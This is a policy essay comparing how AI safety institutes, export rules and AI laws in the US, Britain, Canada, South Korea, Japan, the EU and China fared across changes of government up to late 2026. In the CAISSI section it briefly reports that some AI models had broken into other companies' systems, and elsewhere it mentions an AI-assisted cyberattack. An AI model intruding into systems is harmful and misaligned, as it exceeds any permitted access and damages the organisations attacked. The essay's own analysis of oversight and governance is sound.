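On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump inherited AI policies that President Biden's officials had mostly made in the previous fifteen months. Congress had written hardly any of them into law, and Republicans controlled both chambers, so Trump faced little resistance to changing them. A second, smaller change comes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress while Trump remains president.

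### What existed on 19 January 2025

Biden acted mainly through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies more than a hundred tasks and created the reporting duty for developers under the Defense Production Act. The duty covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Commerce began demanding reports in early 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

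Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By January 2025, it had tested models from both companies, doing some of the testing jointly with its British counterpart.

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation, a week before the inauguration. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and all other countries faced limits on quantity. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

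In March 2024, the White House budget office set rules for the government's own use of AI in memo M-24-10. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI systems. By 1 December 2024, they also had to adopt safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, for any system that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

### What was left a year later, and now

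Trump revoked Order 14110 within hours of taking office, which ended the reporting duty. Commerce never finished the regulation on quarterly reports. Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it, so three days later Trump told officials to review that work and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

Order 14110 did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to carry out some of the order's tasks, so it outlived the order and its future depended on the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He kept it but renamed it and narrowed its mission. The testing agreements also continued and expanded to more companies. By July 2026 the renamed institute was working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as the original two companies, according to Financial Express (2026).

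In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

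The rule was meant partly to stop companies in third countries from passing chips on to China, a problem that persisted. It would have limited sales to places such as Singapore, where Megaspeed, a data-centre company, later faced allegations of passing chips on to China. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

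The budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo keeps the chief AI officers, the published lists and many of the safeguards, which now apply to a single category of "high-impact" AI. It drops requirements to look for discrimination and to let people opt out of some automated decisions. It also gave agencies another year to put the safeguards in place, so in January 2026 they could still run high-impact systems that did not meet them.

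The table shows how each arrangement scores on the four tests of persistence. A single answer in a cell applies to both January and December 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal power | Organisation | Purpose | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Order 14110 | No, although the Defense Production Act would allow a new order | Partly: the responsible bureau exists but runs no such programme | January 2026: no. December 2026: partly, through voluntary tests and incident reports | No |
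| AI Safety Institute | It never had any binding power | Yes, but weaker by December 2026 | Partly: security risks remain, and wider safety work has shrunk | Yes, but it had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 |
| Testing agreements | Unchanged: developers consent | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with more developers |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No: Commerce does not enforce it | Yes: the same bureau controls exports | January 2026: largely no. December 2026: partly, through the rule on rented chips | No |
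| Memo M-24-10 | Yes, through its replacement | Yes | Partly | January 2026: partly. December 2026: the deadline for safeguards has passed |
| Chief AI officers | Yes | Yes | Partly: the White House now describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" | Yes |

### Why some survived

The legal form of these policies was a poor predictor of whether they would last. A budget office memo is about as easy to withdraw as an executive order, yet most of M-24-10 was kept in its successor. The Diffusion Rule was a regulation, which is normally harder to remove, but it lasted four months. Export rules have little procedural protection, and this one had not yet changed how anyone did business. Congress could have cancelled it with the fast procedure for recent rules, but that wasn't necessary.

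Usefulness to the new government better explains what survived. Any administration that wants agencies to adopt AI needs someone in each agency to manage it, and a testing centre can also examine Chinese models. The reporting duty mostly imposed work on companies that Trump wanted to speed up, and the public could not see what the government gained from it. The Diffusion Rule had a powerful opponent in Nvidia, and it annoyed friendly governments left out of its first group.

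Some of the surviving policies were also based on earlier laws and orders. A 2020 law requires the budget office to guide agencies on using AI, and a 2022 law requires agencies to list their AI systems, so the office could rewrite M-24-10 but could hardly withdraw it without a replacement. Trump had also signed an order in December 2020 telling agencies to make such lists and name an official responsible for them. Biden kept that policy, so the basic arrangement has now passed from a Republican president to a Democrat and back. By contrast, the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Order 14110.

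With so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate. The testing centre is the most informative case because it was not backed by statute and did not originate in Trump's first term. Its survival suggests that usefulness can be enough, but this is weak protection because it lasts only as long as those in charge find the centre useful.

### CAISSI from one name to the next

The AI Safety Institute was first renamed on 3 June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre would be the industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary testing agreements and lead unclassified evaluations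 of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and help resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

The institute kept one of its original central tasks, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and gained a new aim, promoting American technology abroad. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that about a year later the institute's partner body, the AI Safety Consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name. One of its six new working groups nevertheless covers the bias and limitations of generative AI, and another covers chemical and biological security.

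The centre then lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns took the job in April and was out in less than a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* relays reports that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. His replacement, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites a department official who said that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in early November.

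By then the White House was taking a closer interest in the centre. In about April, Lutnick had invited two of Trump's advisers, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, which relayed the report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials later said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). All of these sources were anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

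The centre took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence". This change probably means much less than the first. The Pentagon's AI office took a similar name in November and continued the same programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one and that the rules for using them had not changed.

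CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It published technical assessments of Chinese models in 2026 but stopped releasing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House also left it off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, the group that shares information about software flaws. Yet officials relied on its evaluations during the dispute over Fable 5, and it has a role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The centre may therefore have more influence on decisions than it had in 2025, although outsiders know less about what it finds.

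Critics of the move to the White House worry that political advisers could tone down or suppress test results that embarrass the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but the move makes the centre less likely to still function after the next change of president. Career staff in a department usually stay when a president leaves, but White House advisers usually don't. A successor might inherit CAISSI's name and budget without the people who knew how to use its results.

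Trump was president throughout 2026, and Lutnick ran Commerce, so an election cannot explain why the centre lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing reports. It also does not explain why the administration, which had scrapped compulsory reporting in 2025, was asking developers for tests and incident reports in 2026. By then models had become much better at cyberattacks, and some had broken into other companies' systems. Comparing only the last day of one presidency with the first months of the next would miss most of what happened to the centre.

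### The election of November 2026

Counts of the Democratic majority in the House differed for weeks as the last races were decided. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* gave 258 seats, and The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) gave 259. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* gave 260 after a recount in Minnesota ended on 3 December.

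The latest figure is still a media projection. Minnesota's canvassing board was due to certify its result on 8 December, and Louisiana holds two runoffs on 12 December. Republicans are likely to win both, which would make the House 260 to 175. The Senate result is 56 to 44.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
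| End debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 (17%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

If Democrats won both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 30. An override would be harder in the Senate, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but that would gain them little while Trump can veto whatever they pass. It would also let the next Republican majority repeal their laws with 51 votes.

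Before the election Trump said that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, although The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that he later said he might work with Democrats on health care. Republican senators have broken with him over AI before. The 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws in 2025 far exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. However, that vote preserved the status quo, and a majority that large is usually harder to assemble for a new regulator.

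### What the new majorities can do alone

From January, Democrats can decide which bills reach a vote, call hearings and issue subpoenas. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The companies can currently ignore that request. Once the same members chair committees, they can subpoena records of a particular incident, but a standing duty to report would require a new law.

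CAISSI is an obvious subject for hearings, where a committee could ask Raman who decided to stop publishing reports and whether White House advisers see test results first. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's handling of chip exports.

A party can direct a committee's investigations only while it holds the majority. Any test report the committee publishes stays public after that, and state attorneys general or private plaintiffs can use it.

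Democrats have not settled how to organise this work. On 1 December their senators kept Schumer as leader instead of choosing Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues found that Schumer had taken no public position on such a committee. In the House, members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which now includes more than two dozen representatives. It plans to draft bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents, but as a voluntary group it cannot issue subpoenas.

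The majorities may also gain early leverage. Government funding and most of the Defense Production Act expire after 11 December. Negotiators were discussing another stopgap until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If the stopgap also extends the Act, Democrats will have to decide in March whether to renew it and could demand a reporting duty for AI developers in return. Trump could veto the bill, but he would then lose powers he uses for defence production.

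### The pending bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any not passed by 3 January will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the leading proposals. Besides limiting state laws, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and registrations from developers and license the independent organisations that check their work. The July version would give this official 180 days to write rules on matters including the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, as well as catastrophic harm. Trahan's later revision would add disclosures and audits for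 companies that use AI systems to help build new models.

The bill would make some of this harder to undo than anything Biden left behind. A later administration would need a new law to end the reporting duty, and public notice and comment to change the rules. The bill's weak point is that the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, apparently without a Senate vote, and could presumably choose someone with no interest in enforcing the Act. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have written the existing testing centre into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

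National Law Review also lists the AI Kill Switch Act among the proposals with support in both parties. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the general idea as requiring certain companies to keep the ability to stop their systems after a breach. That would be a sensible engineering requirement, but by itself it would leave the decision to stop with the company. The proposals in California would let officials give the order, and a federal law could combine that power with the engineering requirement.

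Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework of six principles that is not yet a bill. It calls for enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. NIST now mostly gives technical advice. If it began writing binding rules, some of the companies and engineers who now help it voluntarily might become more guarded.

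Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. A president who disliked the law could tell the Justice Department to ignore it but could not stop private lawsuits. Of the federal proposals, this one would probably depend least on who wins the next election. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, which is too late for the worst accidents.

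Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Some want the federal government to charter AI companies as it charters banks, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans. Owen Daniels of CSET suggests that Democrats look for overlap with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers subjects such as child protection and electricity prices. Trump might sign a law based on that overlap, but a law limited to those subjects would give no one new authority over frontier models. National Law Review considers legislation on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass.

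### What the outgoing Congress passed

The old Congress had passed no law on frontier models by 4 December, but on 1 December it sent Trump the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill on infrastructure permits that should speed up the construction of data centres and power plants. He was expected to sign it. The Senate had approved the bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), and the House followed by 249 to 176.

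The bill also restrains future presidents directly. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains that the bill's "project certainty" provisions limit the government's ability to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations. Investors wanted this protection because building a power plant takes longer than a presidential term. A company building a data centre would thus have legal protection if the next president changed policy, but CAISSI, which tests the models that run in data centres, has no such protection.

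The annual defence bill could matter more for AI. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that House and Senate leaders agreed to add three chip measures to it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues had described an updated draft with a permanent ban. The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on the machines that make them.

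Neither chamber had passed the final text by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The House's July version also contained a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It was not yet clear whether negotiators had kept it.

If the chip measures become law, they will restore part of what the Diffusion Rule tried to do, in a form that is harder to undo. Trump's officials could abandon Biden's regulation with an announcement, but neither they nor a later administration could end a ban written by Congress that way. A president could still enforce the ban slowly or interpret its exceptions generously. Republicans chaired the committees that cleared these measures, and leaders of both parties supported new chip restrictions before Democrats took over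 any committees. The Nvidia scandal probably contributed more to that support than the election did.

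## AI institutions before and after changes of government in other countries

Britain and the United States each founded an AI testing institute in November 2023 without passing a statute, and in both countries another party took office within fifteen months. The change of government disrupted Britain's institute less. Canada, South Korea and Japan have also changed leaders since they began building AI institutions, and the European Union has elected a new parliament. China has kept the same party and leader in power, which makes it a useful comparison for judging how much would have changed elsewhere without a change of government.

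### Britain: one institute, three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, launched what is now the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 November 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Labour won the election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer's ministers kept both the institute and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. They also went ahead with £8.5 million of research grants that the Conservatives had announced in May, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

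The institute's purpose changed seven months after the election. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. It gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the interior ministry and the defence laboratory (GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). That week, Britain had refused to sign a declaration on ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the two decisions together as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

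That reading fits the politics of the week better than it fits the institute's later work. The institute no longer covers one peripheral subject from its original mission, but it continues the central work of studying whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves and how people might keep control of them. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did, so it was not copying the American name, though ministers may well have had the new administration in mind.

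The institute's funding is harder to compare over time. A forum post on the 2024 election, *The new UK government's stance on AI safety*, puts the Conservatives' promise at about £700 million over seven years, or £100 million a year. Labour gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million but didn't specify the period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If ministers spread the £120 million over four years, the institute's budget would rise to about £96 million a year, close to the Conservative figure. The Conservatives never had to deliver most of what they promised, so the lower figure under Labour isn't proof of a cut.

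Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026. On his first day he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. The unit that screens company takeovers for security risks moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists both moves, neither of which needed a new statute.

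Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake". Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a research group, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up. But Burnham kept the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and gave him a seat at cabinet. In late November the AI Security Institute's website still placed it in the abolished department and listed more than 100 technical staff. The institute is still at least three times the size it was in May 2024. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI.

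The only known interruption to the institute's testing came from the United States. In September 2026 reporters learned that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the American block as a fact.

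Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Most of the companies that give the institute access are American, so the American government can affect its work more quickly than a British election can. A British statute would only partly help, since a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its model off the British market.

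### Britain: the promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle had gone further, promising to put the institute on a statutory basis and to require developers by law to release safety data, as the newsletter Transformer noted the day after the election. By early December 2026, 29 months after the election, the government had published no such bill.

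In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Frank Hansen, a left-wing critic of the party's leadership, argues that Starmer's government gave up the pledge in favour of a much weaker bill on regulating for growth, and he blames the influence of large American technology companies. Newspapers also reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the AI bill to stay in step with Trump. Both explanations are plausible, and American influence may explain why the delay lasted. It does not explain how the delay began, because the pledge had begun to soften before Trump won his election. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's programme, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill.

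Burnham inherited the pledge and has not carried it out either. In September more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to support a bill to ban superintelligence. His government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

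Her objection may have become outdated within days. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government then proposed a clause for the same bill that would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, British officials will for the first time have a legal right to examine a frontier model. The bill's sponsors wrote it to protect essential services from cyberattacks, so the clause's effect would depend largely on when officials may use it and what happens to a company that refuses.

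At the end of November the institute told Burnham in a letter that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations". It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and asked the institute to publish proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on AI safeguards.

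Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated British law. The G20's leaders meet in November 2027, so a frontier AI bill might not appear until 2028. That would leave less than two years before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029.

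Burnham treated AI as "largely peripheral" when he took office, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. His priorities changed more in four months than British AI policy had changed when he replaced Starmer. The attack and the institute's letter explain that shift better than the change of prime minister does.

### Canada: the bill died and the institute lived

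Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Critics complained that the Act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and that it made the minister for industry both the promoter and the regulator of AI. The government proposed amendments in 2023, including duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill never left committee.

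On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and with it every unfinished government bill. The House of Commons can revive such a bill in the next session, but Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return. Carney won, and his new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the old bill would not come back in the same form.

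The Canadian AI Safety Institute, by contrast, needed only a ministry's decision and money from the budget. It opened in November 2024, two months before the bill died, with C$50 million over five years, and it survived Trudeau's resignation and the election.

A statute usually lasts longer than an administrative arrangement once Parliament has passed it, but a bill is more fragile because it has to get through every stage before the government falls or loses interest. C-27 had more than two and a half years and still ran out of time. A minister who wants something in place before the next election may therefore choose an institute over a bill, and end up with a body that tests models but can't compel anyone.

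It is unclear whether the change of leader caused the bill to fail, since it had already stalled and Trudeau might have let it lapse had he stayed. Party competition explains little here, because Solomon, who was reluctant to revive the bill, belonged to the party that had written it.

### South Korea and Japan: laws passed just before a change

South Korea's legislature approved the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Of the 264 members who took part, 260 voted in favour. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June. The Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

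Lee had little reason to oppose the Act. His party already controlled the legislature in 2024, so it was as responsible for the law as Yoon's party was. The Act survived a change of president and of the president's party, but it has not been tested under a president who disliked it. The case shows at most that a political crisis need not stop a law with wide support.

Lee's officials softened the Act in practice. They wrote the decree that supplies its details and delayed fines until at least January 2027. The government did not adopt a proposal from a member of Lee's own party to suspend the regulatory articles for three years. Lee also replaced Yoon's National AI Committee with a National AI Strategy Committee, which the president still chairs. Unlike its British and American counterparts, the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, has a basis in statute. The Act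 expressly allows the science ministry to run such a body but does not require it to, so a minister could still let the institute decline.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. Ishiba announced his resignation on 7 September, less than a week after the Act took full effect. Sanae Takaichi, from the same party, became prime minister on 21 October with a different coalition partner. On 23 December her cabinet adopted the first national AI plan under the Act, which was the main task left by the previous government.

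The Act was easy for the next government to keep because it has no penalties, so no company had a strong reason to lobby against it, and because it set out to promote AI as much as to manage it. Japan's AI Safety Institute predates the Act. It opened in February 2024 under Fumio Kishida and has operated under at least two prime ministers since, all from the Liberal Democratic Party.

### European Union: the law stayed and the dates moved

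The EU had adopted the AI Act, but it was not yet in force, when Europeans elected a new parliament in June 2024. Right-wing parties gained seats. Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the European Commission, and her second team took office on 1 December 2024 with Henna Virkkunen in charge of technology. Since the president stayed and no party took control of Parliament, this was a smaller change than an American or British election can bring. Most of the governments that had approved the Act in the Council were also still in office.

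In February 2025, in the same week as the Paris summit, the new Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay.

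The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the start to depend partly on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council fixed the dates, so another delay would need another law.

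Although partly a retreat, the Omnibus also banned AI tools that produce intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. It strengthened the AI Office's powers over some AI systems and did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on 2 August as planned. On the four tests, the law on frontier models has kept its legal power, its enforcer and its purpose, but its use has barely begun. Companies do not yet have to obey most of the law on high-risk AI.

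The companies' campaign probably helped bring about the delay, and American officials had also attacked European technology rules throughout 2025. The Commission said it delayed the rules because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, leaving companies unsure how to comply. This was true, and it explains why the Commission delayed the rules for high-risk uses but not those for frontier models, whose American developers had at least as much reason to complain.

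### China: change without an election

Xi Jinping has led China's Communist Party since 2012. Li Qiang replaced Li Keqiang as premier in March 2023, but the premier, though formally the head of government, has much less independence than prime ministers elsewhere. If changes of government were the main cause of changes in AI policy, China's policy should have been unusually stable.

In the spring of 2023 the Chinese Communist Party created a new science commission, and China's government founded a National Data Administration that took over some of the internet regulator's work. The regulator's April draft of rules for generative AI included fines of up to 100,000 yuan and would have made providers guarantee that their training data were accurate. The final version, three months later, had no fines of its own and required only that providers take effective steps to improve the data. The cabinet's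 legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of work on AI's "healthy development".

Chatbot registration continued throughout, and officials added rules on particular uses. China lost a planned law, as Canada and Britain did, without any change of ruling party. The Chinese case is evidence that policy can change without elections, but it is weaker evidence of why, because outsiders can't see the arguments behind these decisions.

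### Comparing the cases

| Arrangement | Change of government | Legal power | Organisation | Purpose | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | July 2024, rival party | Never had any | Yes, and larger | Mostly; work on bias ended | Yes |
| UK AISI | July 2026, same party | None yet | Yes, in another department | Yes | Yes, after a reported American block |
| Canada's AI bill | March 2025, same party | Never became law | Never created | Largely abandoned | None |
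| Canada's institute | March 2025, same party | Never had any | Yes | Yes, as far as is known | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | June 2025, rival party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: no fines until at least 2027 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | October 2025, same party | No penalties to lose | Yes | Yes | Yes: first plan adopted |
| EU AI Act | 2024, new parliament, same president | Yes, with some duties postponed | Yes, with a stronger AI Office | Mostly | Just beginning for models |

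No new government in these countries repealed an AI statute or closed a testing institute. Only proposals disappeared, namely the Canadian bill, the EU's liability directive, China's general law and, so far, Britain's frontier bill. Governments that wanted to ease the burden on companies changed dates and fines but kept the statute. This is politically easier than repeal and easier for a later government to reverse, but a company may not notice any difference between a duty that is repeatedly postponed and one that has been repealed.

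The most obvious explanation for why these institutions survived is that no incoming leader opposed them. The same party stayed in power in Canada, in Japan and in Britain's second change of leadership. Among these cases, a rival party took over only in Britain in 2024 and South Korea in 2025, and both incoming parties had already supported the existing arrangement. The United States is the only country here where a new leader had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy, and he revoked its central order within hours of taking office. The other cases don't show that their institutions would have fared better against such a successor, though most of their statutes would have taken longer to repeal.

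Industry pressure could explain the EU's delays and South Korea's gentle start. It explains the growth of Britain's institute less well, unless companies like having their models tested by a body that can't punish them, as some probably do. American influence is a better explanation in Britain than elsewhere, because the institute's testers depend on American companies. It has little to do with Japan's law, which was mild from the start, or with China's.

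The timing complicates all three explanations. Canada's bill died in January 2025, Britain renamed its institute and the EU withdrew its liability proposal in February, and China dropped its general law from the plan in May. Trump had just returned to office, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made many governments worry about falling behind. A shared change in mood could have led to all four decisions, whoever was in power. By late 2026, after the AI incidents, that change had partly reversed, and Burnham was asking for controls that Starmer had put off.

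Counting how many institutes have survived cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have survived at least six changes of leader in total. If each change had a one-in-four chance of closing the institute, there would still be about an 18% chance (0.75⁶) that none closed, so a perfect record is compatible with a considerable risk. The cases are also not independent, because these governments founded their institutes within about a year of one another, belong to the same international network and watch what the others do. The periods are short too. South Korea's Act has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission has had its power to fine model developers for four months.

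## Theories of how governments bind their successors

Outside the United States, no new leader has yet wanted to get rid of any of these AI laws or institutes. Lawmakers who expect such a leader can try to entrench their policy, that is, make it harder to change than an ordinary law or policy. They usually give up some of their own control by doing so, because a regulator with the power to defy future ministers can also use it against the current one.

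### Why a government ties its own hands

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the best-known explanation in the late 1980s. A group that wins power can design an agency however it likes, but opponents who win a later election can redirect or wreck it. Moe therefore expects winners to protect the agency while they hold power. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the methods Moe had in mind. Lawmakers can write detailed rules into the statute, hire professionals who will defend their autonomy, limit political oversight, put the agency in a friendly part of the government, and give judges a larger role.

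These protections tend to make the agency worse at its job. Moe thought political uncertainty leads winners to choose designs they would never choose on technical grounds. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), he also pointed out that winners can impose a durable agency that leaves the losers worse off, because people who lose a political fight can't walk away as they could from a bad business deal.

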